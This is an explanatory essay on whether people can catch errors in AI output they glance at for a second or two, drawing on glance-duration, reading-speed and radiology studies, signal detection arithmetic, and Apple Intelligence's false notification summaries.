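# Can people oversee AI output they see for only a second?

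## What a one-second look is and what oversight asks of it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that a person checks what an AI system produces or does well enough to notice when it is wrong, and has the power to stop or correct it. Much AI output now reaches people in short forms that interrupt them, and if they check it at all, they look for only a second or a few seconds. The overseer people usually picture has more time, like a radiologist reviewing a scan that an AI has marked up.

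Take a phone on a kitchen table. Eleven messages have come in from a family group chat, and an AI feature on the phone has condensed them into one line on the lock screen: "Grandma home from hospital, dinner Sunday." What an aunt actually wrote is that the doctors might let her go home by Sunday. The man at the stove reads the line and turns back to his pan. (Apple suspended summaries like this for news apps in early 2025, after false ones had gone out.)

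Or take a nurse whose watch buzzes during a meeting. A colleague asks if she can work Thursday instead of Friday. Below the message, the watch shows an AI-written reply, "Yes, Friday works," which she can send with one tap.

A programmer has asked an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks on her computer, to clear out a project's old files. A permission prompt pops up, a box where she can allow or deny a command that deletes a folder. She has already answered thirteen of these this afternoon. The folder named in this one is one level too high, so the command would delete the whole project. Researchers have begun to measure how many harmful actions people catch at such prompts.

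The nurse can spot the mistake from the screen alone, because the question and the wrong answer appear next to each other. The programmer can see the command but must also remember how her folders are arranged. The man at the stove can't spot the mistake unless he opens the chat, because nothing in the summary looks wrong.

### How long people look

"One second" is shorthand here for a glance, a single short look at a display that lasts from under a second to several seconds. People usually take one while doing something else.

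Some of the closest measurements come from a study of the Apple Watch in 2015. Barry Brown and three colleagues gave twelve people watches and wearable cameras, which recorded 1,009 interactions over 34 days, according to Stockholm University, where most of the team worked. *Apple Watch Owners Glance at Their Wrists 60 to 80 Times* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2015), which drew on this study and a survey of watch owners, reported that checking the time took 3.8 seconds on average. The average across all uses, including scrolling through messages, was 6.7 seconds.

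The time available for reading is even shorter than 3.8 seconds. In one filmed clip, a woman is typing on a laptop on a train when a message arrives on her watch. She starts typing again 3.34 seconds after her wrist first moves, and her arm is moving for more than half of that time. She holds the watch in view for about 1.45 seconds before she turns away, and the message is still sliding onto the screen for nearly all of that time. The researchers concluded that she dismissed the message after recognising fewer than three words, perhaps only the sender's name.

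A much larger study, *Quantifying Sources and Types of Smartwatch Usage Sessions* (Visuri, Sarsenbayeva and colleagues, 2017), used logs instead of cameras. It analysed about 800,000 sessions from 307 people with Android watches and reported that half the sessions lasted less than five seconds. However, these watches switch off their own screens after five seconds, and in one large part of the data 22% of sessions lasted exactly that long. The logs record when a screen was lit, not when somebody was looking at it, so a five-second session could contain a one-second look or no look at all. The study is therefore good evidence that watch use is brief and frequent (people with at least a week of data averaged 142 sessions a day), but weaker evidence of how long any single look lasts.

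Smart glasses show text in front of the eye, so reading it takes no arm movement, but the text is no shorter. In *Five-day research-in-the-wild observation of notifications on smartglasses* (Plabst, Plabst and colleagues, 2025), eight people wore a pair that shows up to 410 characters of each notification. The paper puts the average adult's notifications at around 200 a day, or about one every five minutes of waking life.

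### What oversight requires

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight more strictly than the definition at the top. It describes oversight as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, and judges its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. "Deliberate" means that an organisation has to assign people to the job and train them for it. By that standard, neither the man at the stove nor the nurse is an overseer. The programmer is a harder case, because nobody trained her for the role but the agent's design gives it to her fourteen times in an afternoon. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm creates an illusion of control.

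Their account of what monitoring requires is also useful for short looks. The relevant cues must be available, and the person must detect them and interpret them correctly. To intervene, the person must then be able to act, and an action must be feasible at that moment. Their list of obstacles to detection includes insufficient presentation time.

The European Union has put a similar list into law. Article 14 of its AI Act covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the current text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply such a system in a form that lets its overseers do several things, in proportion to the circumstances:

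- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically
- interpret that output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- halt the system with a stop button or something like it

For systems that identify people remotely from their bodies or faces, the article also requires that two competent people each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though the law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

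Article 14's requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the start at 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A message summary, a suggested reply or a coding assistant would not normally count as high-risk. For such uses, Article 14 matters mostly as a statement of what lawmakers think an overseer needs. A person can meet some of those needs beforehand, for example by learning that AI summaries drop words like "might", but they have to interpret the particular line on the screen during the look.

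### Three steps between an error and its correction

For a person to stop an error, three things have to happen in order. The person looks, notices that something is wrong, and acts on it. As probabilities:

P(error stopped) = P(looks) × P(notices, given a look) × P(acts, given noticing)

This is the multiplication rule for a sequence of events. The steps don't have to be independent, because each probability is calculated only over the cases that passed the previous step. The middle term covers both taking in what is on the display and recognising that it is wrong, which can fail separately.

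Put in some invented numbers. Suppose a person looks at 80% of AI outputs, notices 30% of the errors among those, and acts on 70% of the errors noticed. Then

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168

so the catch rate, the share of errors that the person notices and stops, is about 17%. If 50 outputs arrive each day and 2% of them are wrong, there is one error a day on average, and about 0.83 errors a day get through. Over a hundred days that makes 100 errors. The person never looks at 20 of them, looks at 56 without seeing anything wrong, notices 7 but lets them go, and stops 17.

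The product can never be larger than its smallest term. If this person looked at every output and acted on every suspicion, the catch rate would rise only to 30%, because they would still miss seven problems in ten. Doubling the noticing rate to 60% and changing nothing else would raise the catch rate slightly more, to 34%. A designer who makes a notification harder to ignore is improving the first term, which in this example was already the highest of the three.

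For a permission prompt, 0.8 may be too low in one sense, since the agent waits until the user answers. But a programmer can find the "allow" button without reading the command above it, and only a look at the command counts. For watch notifications, 0.8 is probably far too high. Visuri and colleagues found that only 9.4% of notifications led to a session. Many came from utility and travel apps and may not have deserved a look, so we can't assume the same figure holds for AI output. If it did, the catch rate in the example would drop to about 2%.

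The harm from an error that nobody looks at also depends on the kind of output. A false summary misleads only those who read it, but one that makes an urgent message sound trivial can do harm by leading people not to open the message. An unanswered permission prompt typically leaves the agent waiting, so the harm comes when someone clicks "allow" without reading it.

The noticing rate in the formula has to come from the looks people take in everyday life. A laboratory volunteer who knows the task is to find mistakes, and has nothing else to do, will probably notice more of them than someone who is cooking. Multiplying the volunteer's noticing rate by an everyday looking rate would give a catch rate that is too high.

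### Hits, misses and false alarms

The arithmetic so far has left out the outputs that were right. A person who rejects everything would catch every error but be useless as an overseer. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for decisions made on uncertain evidence, covers both missed errors and wrongly rejected outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applied it to people looking for inaccurate or unfair AI output. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) applied it to AI models that check other models, and its terms fit a human checker just as well. A hit is the rejection of an error, and a false alarm is the rejection of something correct.

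The table extends the invented example to a hundred days, or 5,000 outputs. It also assumes that the person wrongly rejects 2.5% of the correct outputs he or she looks at.

| | AI output is wrong (100) | AI output is right (4,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Person rejects it | Hit: 17 | False alarm: 98 |
| Person lets it through | Miss: 83 | Correct acceptance: 4,802 |

The base rate is how often errors occur among all the outputs a person sees, here 2%. With errors this rare, only 17 of this person's 115 rejections were right, roughly one in seven, even though the person seldom rejects a correct output. Overall accuracy is 96.4%, but a person who accepted everything without looking would score 98%. Accuracy also gives equal weight to a deleted project and a needless "deny". When errors are rare, the catch rate and the false-alarm rate have to be reported together.

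They also have to stay apart because a person can catch more errors for two quite different reasons. One is sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones. The other is response bias, the person's general readiness to reject. The theory pictures the evidence of a problem as varying in strength from output to output, stronger on average when the output is wrong, with the person rejecting whatever lies above some threshold. Its two standard measures are

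d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations. A higher d′ means better discrimination. A positive c means that the person leans towards letting things through.

Among the outputs that the person in the example looks at, the hit rate is 21% and the false-alarm rate is 2.5%. That gives a d′ of about 1.15 and a c of about 1.38, which is a strong lean towards acceptance. Suppose a warning makes the same person more suspicious, but no better at telling errors from correct outputs, until c reaches zero. Over the hundred days, the person would stop 57 errors instead of 17, but would also reject about 1,100 correct outputs, or eleven a day. Some people would accept that many false alarms for commands that delete files, but probably no one would for dinner plans.

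### Failing to look and going along

Automation complacency and automation bias lower the catch rate at different points. Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, usually after it has worked well for a while. It mainly lowers the probability of looking, as when a programmer clicks "allow" without reading the command. Bias means giving too much weight to the machine's advice, which lowers the probabilities of noticing and acting. A biased programmer reads the command, has a faint sense that the folder is wrong, and decides that the agent probably knows better. A reminder to check might help with complacency and do nothing for bias.

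In practice, automation bias and complacency overlap, as when someone looks at a command without taking it in. Article 14 uses "automation bias" for any tendency to rely on output automatically, which is broad enough to include complacency. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the experiments, noted that researchers had usually treated the two separately, and proposed a single model based on attention to explain both. It found that complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. The man at the stove, the nurse in her meeting and the woman typing on the train were all in that position before the AI showed them anything.

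## How much a person can read and judge in one or two seconds

To notice an error on a display, people have to move their eyes to it, settle on some part of it, read a few words, and compare them with what they already know. Then they have to decide whether to do anything, all before they turn back to their cooking or their meeting.

### Four words a second

When people read, their eyes stop for about 200 to 250 milliseconds, take in seven or eight letters clearly, and jump to the next spot. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, or about four a second. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute.

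Suppose a phone shows this 15-word notification: "Your appointment with Dr Patel has moved to Thursday at three, please reply by noon." An average reader needs 3.8 seconds to read it. In one second they get as far as "Dr", and in two seconds as far as "moved to", so they stop just before "Thursday", which is probably the word most worth checking.

Skimming can be two to four times as fast as ordinary reading, but people understand less of the text (Rayner, Schotter and colleagues, 2016, *So Much to Read, So Little Time*). A skimmer could reach the end of the notification in one or two seconds and know that an appointment has moved, without being sure of the new time.

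Some old reading tests come close to measuring how fast people can check a text. Each short paragraph contained one word that spoiled the sense, and students had to mark it. In an example quoted by Brysbaert, somebody goes downtown for shoes and gets home to find they have forgotten to go to the flower-store for them. Students read about 309 words a minute on an easy test of this kind, and between 130 and 212 on two tests with college-level text. The harder text explains some of that drop, so it doesn't cleanly measure how much checking slows reading. The students also had two advantages over someone checking AI output on a phone, because they knew that every paragraph contained a mistake and they could find it from the paragraph alone.

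| What the person is doing | Words per minute | Seconds for 15 words |
|---|---|---|
| Skimming, at two to four times the average speed | 476–952 | 0.9–1.9 |
| Reading, fast adult | 300 | 3.0 |
| Reading, average adult | 238 | 3.8 |
| Reading, slow adult | 175 | 5.1 |
| Marking a wrong word, easy text | 309 | 2.9 |
| Marking a wrong word, college-level text | 130–212 | 4.2–6.9 |

The man at the stove can read the six-word summary on the kitchen phone, "Grandma home from hospital, dinner Sunday," in a second and a half. The 410 characters on the smart glasses that Plabst and colleagues tested make about 68 words, which take about 17 seconds to read.

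### What people do well at a glance

People take in pictures much faster than text. They can tell a natural scene from a man-made one after as little as 16 milliseconds, according to research reviewed in *Performance and confusion effects for gist perception of scenes*. Psychologists call this rapid overall impression of a scene its gist.

People can also get the gist of a web page at a glance. Jahanian, Keshvari and Rosenholtz (2018), in *Web pages*, showed students screenshots of web pages for 120 milliseconds, less time than the eyes typically rest on one spot. The students sorted the pages into ten types, such as news, shopping and blogs, and got 47% right, compared with 10% for guessing. When the researchers made the text unreadable, the score fell only to 43%, so most of the information came from layout and pictures. In a separate test, students correctly said whether the menu ran along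 the top or down the side 85% of the time. They were worse at saying whether a page contained an advert, getting 65% right, compared with 50% for guessing. Only one student in ten noticed an advert whose text was formatted much like the rest of its page. The researchers pointed out that web designers want visitors to find the menu but may have reasons to disguise an advert.

People also register very short sentences quickly, though perhaps not their meaning. In *Language at a glance*, Fallon and Pylkkänen (2024) showed people three words at a time for 300 milliseconds and recorded the magnetic fields of their brains. Within about 130 milliseconds, "nurses clean wounds" produced more activity in one language area than a list such as "hearts lungs livers". "Wounds clean nurses" also produced this early response, so it seems to depend on whether the words have the form of a simple sentence,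 not on whether they make sense. The participants only had to say whether a second string matched the first, so the experiment didn't measure how soon they would have noticed the nonsense.

*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment in which experienced radiologists saw mammograms for half a second, long enough for their eyes to stop at perhaps two places. With images of a single breast, they told abnormal from normal with a d′ of 1.16. (A d′ of 0 is guessing. A d′ of 1 means about 69% correct when half the images are abnormal and the viewer favours neither answer.) They did no better than chance when asked to mark where the abnormality was. They did do better than chance with images of a patient's healthy breast when the cancer was in the other one. They were apparently responding to something in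 the overall texture of the tissue rather than to a lump they had spotted.

BWH Bulletin's *Radiologists Detect Breast Cancer in 'Blink of an Eye'* (2016), a hospital newsletter's account of the study, reports that the radiologists identified about 75% of abnormal mammograms. That miss rate is similar to the 20–30% that Evans and colleagues cite for breast screening in North America, but the false-alarm rate is much higher. A viewer with a d′ of about 1 who catches 75% of abnormal images must also flag roughly a third of the normal ones, while ordinary screening calls back about 10% of women. About three in every thousand women screened have cancer, so screening a thousand women with half-second glimpses would catch about two of the three cancers and flag more than 300 healthy women. This comparison is rough because the experiment didn't use a normal mix of patients. The researchers wrote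 that nobody would suggest basing a diagnosis on a first glimpse.

Judgments made from a first glimpse are also inconsistent. In *Reliability of radiologists’ first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram* (Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues, 2023), 39 radiologists rated the same 160 mammograms twice, at least a month apart, after seeing each for half a second. Only 13 agreed with their own earlier ratings well enough to meet the usual minimum standard for reliability, and none reached the level that counts as good. Agreement between different radiologists was poor. The researchers warned that radiologists should keep searching even when an image gives them no bad feeling, because it may still be abnormal.

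The same caution applies to anyone glancing at AI output. If something suddenly seems off, it may well be worth a second look. The man at the stove feels no alarm at his summary, but that is very weak evidence that it's right.

### Recognising a pattern and checking a claim

The radiologists' skill requires practice and a visible difference, on average, between abnormal and normal breasts in the image itself. A text notification rarely meets these two requirements. The radiologists tested in *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) had each read at least 2,000 scans in the previous year. Untrained people can't do the task in half a second, and in this study they did not consistently improve when they could look for as long as they liked.

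Untrained people can learn some of the skill of judging mammograms. Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023), in *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, gave 15 untrained people nine sessions in which they judged mammograms and received feedback only on the category of each image. Twelve of the 15 got better at judging every type of abnormal image in the study.

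A notification that says an appointment was "moved to Thursday" looks the same whether the appointment is on Thursday or Tuesday. To check it, the reader has to remember what the clinic said or open the clinic's message. Practice at reading other notifications doesn't supply that fact. Readers also get little feedback. A radiologist can find out what a biopsy showed, but someone who reads a slightly wrong summary of a family chat may never learn that it was wrong.

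Judging output at a glance depends on whether correct and incorrect versions look different on the screen to that person, which can happen with words as well as pictures. A programmer who has read thousands of delete commands might well notice one that ends a folder too early, because the error has a recognisable shape. The nurse's wrong reply is also visible, although she finds it by comparing two short messages, not by recognising a pattern. An AI's false sentences usually come in the same font and confident tone as its true ones, so the reader is worse off than Jahanian's students, who at least had some adverts that stood out.

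### What a longer look adds

A simple model from the psychology of decisions puts the trade-off between speed and accuracy into one line:

accuracy = Φ(k√t)

Here t is the viewing time in seconds and k is the strength of the evidence on the screen. Φ converts a position on the bell curve into a probability. It is the inverse of the z used for d′.

The square root comes from adding up noisy hints. If each moment of looking gives the person a small hint about whether the output is right, the useful part of the hints adds up steadily, to kt after t seconds. The random part sometimes points one way and sometimes the other, so it partly cancels and grows only with √t. The person picks the answer the total supports, and the chance that this is correct depends on the useful part divided by the random part, kt/√t = k√t.

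The values of k below are made up to show the range. The highest might fit the nurse's case, since the nurse has the question and the wrong answer side by side.

| Looking time | k = 0 (nothing on screen) | k = 0.5 (weak evidence) | k = 1.5 (strong evidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 50% | 69% | 93% |
| 2 seconds | 50% | 76% | 98% |
| 4 seconds | 50% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 16 seconds | 50% | 98% | nearly 100% |

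One second is nearly enough when the evidence is strong, but when it is weak, a person has to look four times as long to double the value inside the brackets. When k is zero, accuracy stays at 50% however long they look. The man at the stove is in this position if he has only the summary to go on.

These percentages assume that half the outputs are wrong and that the person has no leaning towards accepting or rejecting. In everyday use, errors are rare and people lean strongly towards accepting. In the model, d′ equals 2k√t, so with weak evidence d′ is 1 for a one-second look and 2 for a four-second look. Someone who wrongly rejects only 2.5% of correct outputs, like the person in the earlier example, would catch about 17% of the errors they look at for one second and about 52% of those they look at for four. For a person who seldom rejects anything, a few extra seconds can therefore triple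 the share of errors caught, even though accuracy in the table rises by only 15 points.

In practice, looking longer can help less than the formula predicts. *Finding cancer in mammograms* describes an earlier experiment by Evans and colleagues in which radiologists' d′ was about 0.7 after a quarter of a second and only about 1 after two seconds. The formula predicts about 2 for that eightfold increase in viewing time. The gain was probably smaller because the later hints mostly repeated the earlier ones. The first-impression study by Raat and colleagues fits this explanation. Radiologists who could look at each image for as long as they wanted, but were told not to search it, did not consistently do better than those who saw it for half a second.

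Radiologists detect abnormalities better when they have time to search the image. Raat and colleagues cite a d′ of 1.9 for mammograms and 2.5 for chest X-rays when radiologists can inspect the images freely, compared with about 1 for either when the images are flashed briefly. Experts also search efficiently. *Spotting lesions in thorax X-rays at a glance* describes a study in which radiologists had looked at two-thirds of the cancers within the first second of viewing a mammogram.

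With text, a person gets the evidence in steps. Someone reading the appointment notification from the start learns nothing about the day for the first two seconds, then learns which day it is from the ninth word. If the day is wrong and they remember the right one, an extra quarter of a second can determine whether they catch the mistake. A designer could help by putting the word that most needs checking first.

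### The two-second rule for car displays

In voluntary guidelines for displays built into cars, the US road safety agency NHTSA (2013) recommended that drivers be able to complete any task on the display with glances of two seconds or less, and no more than 12 seconds of looking away from the road in total. It also recommended that cars block tasks that exceed these limits while someone is driving.

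The limit is based on crash risk. Police reported distraction in 17% of crashes in 2010, about 899,000 of them, but their reports often don't record what distracted the driver. Researchers have therefore fitted volunteers' cars with cameras and sensors and recorded ordinary driving, including any crashes and near-crashes. In the best-known project, the 100-Car study, Klauer, Dingus and colleagues (2006) found that glances away from the road totalling more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. NHTSA considered other measures of distraction, such as how well drivers keep to their lane, but rejected them because none had an established link to crash risk.

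Carmakers can test a task in a driving simulator that records where people look, or with a method called occlusion, in which a shutter blocks the person's view of the display and opens for 1.5 seconds at a time. To meet the guideline, the person must finish the task within 12 seconds of open time, which is eight views. Occlusion is a good test of whether a driver can put a task down and pick it up again. But people only have to complete a task, such as choosing a destination, and don't have to judge whether the information on the display is true, so a navigation system that gave wrong directions could pass.

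The two-second limit is meant to keep drivers' attention on the road. It doesn't show that two seconds are enough to judge what is on the display. At average reading speed, a driver can read eight words in that time. NHTSA recommended against showing drivers any text messages to read, though an earlier draft would have allowed a limited number of characters. A company that shortens its AI's messages to fit a two-second glance may well make them less distracting, but it can't cite the limit as evidence that people will catch mistakes in them.

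### Switching back and forth

Part of every interruption is spent switching to the display and back. For the woman on the train, the switch took more than half of the interruption. The remaining time would have been enough to read about six words at average speed, but the message was still sliding onto the screen. (NHTSA also wants carmakers to block automatically scrolling text for drivers.) The filmed times don't include the mental part of the switch, such as remembering where she was in her sentence. Someone holding a half-finished thought also has a reason to look away sooner.

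*Exploring the Design Space of Glanceable Smartwatch Feedback Displays* (Li, Newman and Klasnja, 2026) describes an online experiment with an interruption of this kind. The 202 participants played a memory game and pressed a key to bring up a picture of a smartwatch showing the time and their progress towards 10,000 steps. The picture stayed up for five seconds while the game kept running. Fifteen seconds after the picture disappeared, participants had to report the time and the percentage of the goal. They had all practised with their display beforehand.

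The median error was 14 percentage points, and a quarter of the estimates were off by 47 points or more. The short viewing time doesn't account for all of this error, because participants also had to remember the number through 15 seconds of a memory game, and some of the 16 displays were very coarse. One design added a flower for every 20% of the goal, so at 36% it showed one flower, and a person who read it perfectly would have answered 20%. Displays that used flowers or cartoon characters produced larger errors than plain charts, and participants found it harder to shift their attention between those displays and the game.

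Making the progress display larger or more eye-catching had no measurable effect on accuracy. Asking people how well a display works for them can be misleading. Former smartwatch owners rated the displays as more useful than people who had never owned one did, but their errors were about seven points larger.

### Deciding with AI advice and too little time

The AI's output can interfere with the last step of a glance, the decision. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens by applying a set of logical rules. Some saw an AI's recommendation and a short explanation before they decided. Others had to give their own answer first, got no help, or received a mixture. In the main experiment, with 316 people, half of the design added time pressure, using one timer for the whole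 session and another for each puzzle.

The researchers counted overreliance, which means following the AI when it was wrong. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first overrelied more than people in the other conditions and answered faster. The researchers didn't find this pattern without time pressure. They explain the pattern by anchoring, the tendency to start from the first answer one sees and adjust away from it. Adjusting takes effort and time, so people in a hurry stop sooner and end up closer to that first answer.

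Notification summaries and suggested replies nearly always show the AI's version first. For example, a nurse in a meeting sees "Yes, Friday works" on her watch before she has composed her own answer. Because she is in a meeting, she can feel rushed even without a countdown.

More time doesn't help in every case. Swaroop and colleagues describe another experiment, in which Rastogi and colleagues gave people longer to decide and found that they relied less on the AI's answer and more on their own knowledge. Cao and colleagues studied people who answer first and see the AI's advice afterwards, and found that time pressure could raise or lower their reliance on it, depending on the task and when the pressure began. A puzzle with several rules takes much longer than a glance, so these experiments don't show how large the effect would be on a watch.

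In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off between five-minute blocks. Once people had worked under time pressure, their behaviour stayed much the same after the timer was removed, which suggests that hurried habits can persist. If that also holds for permission prompts, the programmer who has rushed through thirteen of them may rush through the fourteenth, even if she has plenty of time to read it.

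## Errors that leave no sign on the screen

More reading time might help the programmer, because the command that would delete her project is on her screen. It can't help the man at the stove, because the evidence against his summary is in the aunt's message, which isn't on his screen. His situation is the k = 0 case of the speed-accuracy formula.

AI errors differ in how much of the evidence against them reaches the screen:

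- A visible failure shows on the display itself, as an error message, a failed test or a garbled sentence. People can spot it without knowing anything about the subject.
- An implausible claim reads smoothly but conflicts with something the reader knows.
- A plausible false claim conflicts with nothing the reader knows.
- An omission leaves out something the reader needed, and every word that remains may be true.

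Plausible false claims and omissions are silent errors, mistakes that leave no visible sign on the screen. Whether a claim is plausible depends partly on the reader. In One Foot Tsunami's *Notification Summary Miscues* (2025), a blogger describes an iPhone summary of an email that gave the price of a used book as $427 instead of $4.27. He noticed because he would never buy a used book that cost that much. If he had just ordered a phone, the same price might have looked right.

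### Apple's false news summaries

The best-known silent errors in notifications came from Apple Intelligence, the AI features on recent iPhones, iPads and Macs. One feature condenses several alerts from an app into a single line, which Apple describes as "easier to understand at a glance."

On 21 November 2024, Apple Intelligence combined three New York Times alerts into one notification that began "Netanyahu arrested." The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister, but nobody had arrested him. A ProPublica journalist posted a screenshot of the notification, which the BBC could not verify.

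Apple's AI notification summaries reached Britain in the second week of December 2024. Within days, some iPhones showed an alert under the BBC's name that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself." Mangione, accused of murdering the chief executive of an American health insurer, had not shot himself. The alert's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. The BBC announced on 13 December that it had complained to Apple, according to The Star's *BBC complains to Apple over fake news AI notification* (2024).

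The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* reported that two more false alerts appeared on 3 January 2025, before Apple had replied. One announced that Littler had won the world darts championship when the final was still hours away, and the other was about the tennis player Rafael Nadal. Later that month, Classic FM (2025) carried a Sky News report with four more examples, from Sky News and the Telegraph.

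The table sets these summaries beside the facts and lists what might have made a reader suspicious.

| Summary | What had happened | Possible ground for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu arrested | A court had issued a warrant | The arrest of a serving prime minister would have filled every news app |
| Luigi Mangione shoots himself | He was alive and in custody | Prisoners don't normally have guns |
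| Luke Littler won the championship | He had won the semi-final | The final was not until that evening |
| "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | The story was about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player | Nadal is Spanish |
| Gisèle Pelicot "defended her convictions" | She explained why she went to court, after a court convicted the men who raped her | She was the victim, though "convictions" can also mean beliefs |
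| Starmer backs farmers over a tax on inheritance | A supermarket chain had backed them against him | He would have been reversing his own policy |
| Jess Phillips, a minister, calls for a new inquiry into grooming gangs | She said there could be one if victims asked for it | None without following the story closely |
| Prison officer filmed having sex with inmate | A court had jailed the officer for 15 months | None, because the summary was true but left out the news |

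Only the Nadal alert contained a clue to its error, the word "Brazilian" next to a famous Spaniard's name. To catch most of the others, readers had to remember a fact that wasn't on the screen. It was public knowledge that Mangione was in custody, and Mediaite's *Apple Takes Heat Over False AI-Generated ‘News’ Alert* mentioned it in the same paragraph as the error. But someone glancing at a phone had to recall it unprompted, while the false headline appeared to come from the BBC and sat beside two accurate ones.

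Doubt is also a poor guide to whether news is true, because true news is often surprising. The killing that Mangione was accused of would have looked implausible too. A reader who dismissed every surprising alert would catch some false ones but also reject a lot of real news.

The published examples probably overrepresent errors with a clue in them, because they became known when somebody noticed them and took a screenshot. A summary that gave the wrong day for an ordinary council meeting would probably not have made the news. Apple has not said how many reports of bad summaries it received, and nobody seems to have measured how many readers believed the false ones.

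The publishers were badly placed to catch these errors because the only human reviewer was the person holding the phone. As Willison (2024), a programmer who writes about language models, understood it, a small model on each phone wrote the summaries. The BBC pointed out that most people's summaries were probably unique, since each phone combines different alerts. Willison argued that nobody should let a language model write headlines without human review.

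### What Apple changed

Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps on 16 January 2025, according to Axios' *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors* (2025). It kept them for other apps but put them in italics. The Decoder's *Apple pauses AI-generated news summaries after serious accuracy issues surface* reported that Apple also added a warning about mistakes and a way to turn summaries off from the lock screen. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted the news summaries to stay off until there was "zero risk" of inaccurate headlines.

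Apple brought news notification summaries back in a test version of iOS 26 in July 2025 and released them to everyone that autumn. People choosing which apps to summarise now see a red warning beside the news category: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* noted that no other category had one. *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026) described the warning as still in place in August 2026.

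9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* describes two further changes. Each summarised news alert permanently shows the label "Summarized by Apple Intelligence," and the first one also has options to continue with summaries or turn them off.

The label keeps readers from mistaking Apple's words for the BBC's. But it appears on accurate and inaccurate summaries alike, so it can't help anyone tell them apart. At most, it might make people more likely to doubt summaries in general (a lower c). The red warning to verify information appears when people switch the feature on, perhaps months before they see a summary that needs checking.

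Apple also improved the underlying models. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer used to see about one inaccurate summary a week and could not recall seeing any after the feature returned. There may well have been fewer errors. But unless he was comparing the summaries with the original stories, he could have had the same experience if the obvious errors had gone and the plausible ones had stayed.

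A test that doesn't depend on readers noticing errors is more informative. AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) gave Apple's model 900 deliberately ambiguous social scenarios. In 15% of them, the summary asserted a connection that was not in the text, compared with 6% for a smaller Google model. Of the connections Apple's model invented, 72% followed a stereotype. The non-profit reached the model through Apple's developer tools, as The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains, and chose difficult scenarios, so 15% is not an everyday error rate. Apple has since announced a new generation of Apple Intelligence, which may do better (*WWDC26*, 2026).

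### What a summary leaves out

Omissions are harder to notice than false claims because they leave no wrong word to notice. In *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (Glassman and Kummerfeld, 2024), Glassman, a computer scientist, describes an omission she encountered when she searched Google for how the chance of having twins changes with a mother's age. An AI-written answer gave rates between 5.1% and 6.9% for women in several age groups over 35. A second automatic answer further down the page gave the same numbers, which seemed to confirm them.

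Both answers came from the same web page. She opened it and found that the figures applied only to women using assisted reproductive technology, where doctors often transfer more than one embryo. The answers had also left out the page's even higher rate for women under 35. The numbers were correct, but they didn't answer her question. She had found them surprisingly high, yet they fitted her belief that older mothers have more twins.

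A search about folate, a vitamin that doctors recommend in pregnancy, went better. Google showed two recommended doses. Each looked reasonable alone, but they differed by a factor of ten, so she opened both sources. One dose came from a 1992 recommendation, and the other was only for higher-risk pregnancies.

Glassman and Kummerfeld call an interface "AI-resilient" if it helps people notice the choices an AI has made and gives them enough context to judge those choices. They point out that design guidelines tend to focus on letting people dismiss or correct an AI's output, which doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed anything wrong. They also doubt that an AI will reliably flag its own omissions, since it may be confidently wrong about what matters. Instead of a summary, they prefer a display that keeps the original text visible.

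Some omissions show up only across many summaries. When AI Forensics had Apple's model summarise 200 generated news stories, the summaries mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time if the character was white, 64% if Black, and more than 80% if Hispanic or Asian. A person who reads only one summary, with no mention of ethnicity, can't notice this pattern.

Whether something counts as an omission also depends on the reader, so no single rule about what to leave out would suit everyone. *From Overwhelmed to Overview* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied an Android app that used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to summarise notifications. Over three months, 79 adults received 499 summaries. The researchers also interviewed 20 people who had used the app for at least a week. One wanted to know only that an invoice had arrived, without the date or time. Another wanted to be sure of hearing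 about a water shutdown at the library.

The interviewees most wanted summaries when notifications had piled up, when they were tired, or when they had only a few minutes. They were also least likely to check a summary at those times. The app displayed the original notifications above the summary, so checking was easy, but one student liked being able to read the summary and then clear everything without going through the notifications. If the summary has left something out, clearing the notifications also removes the evidence of the omission.

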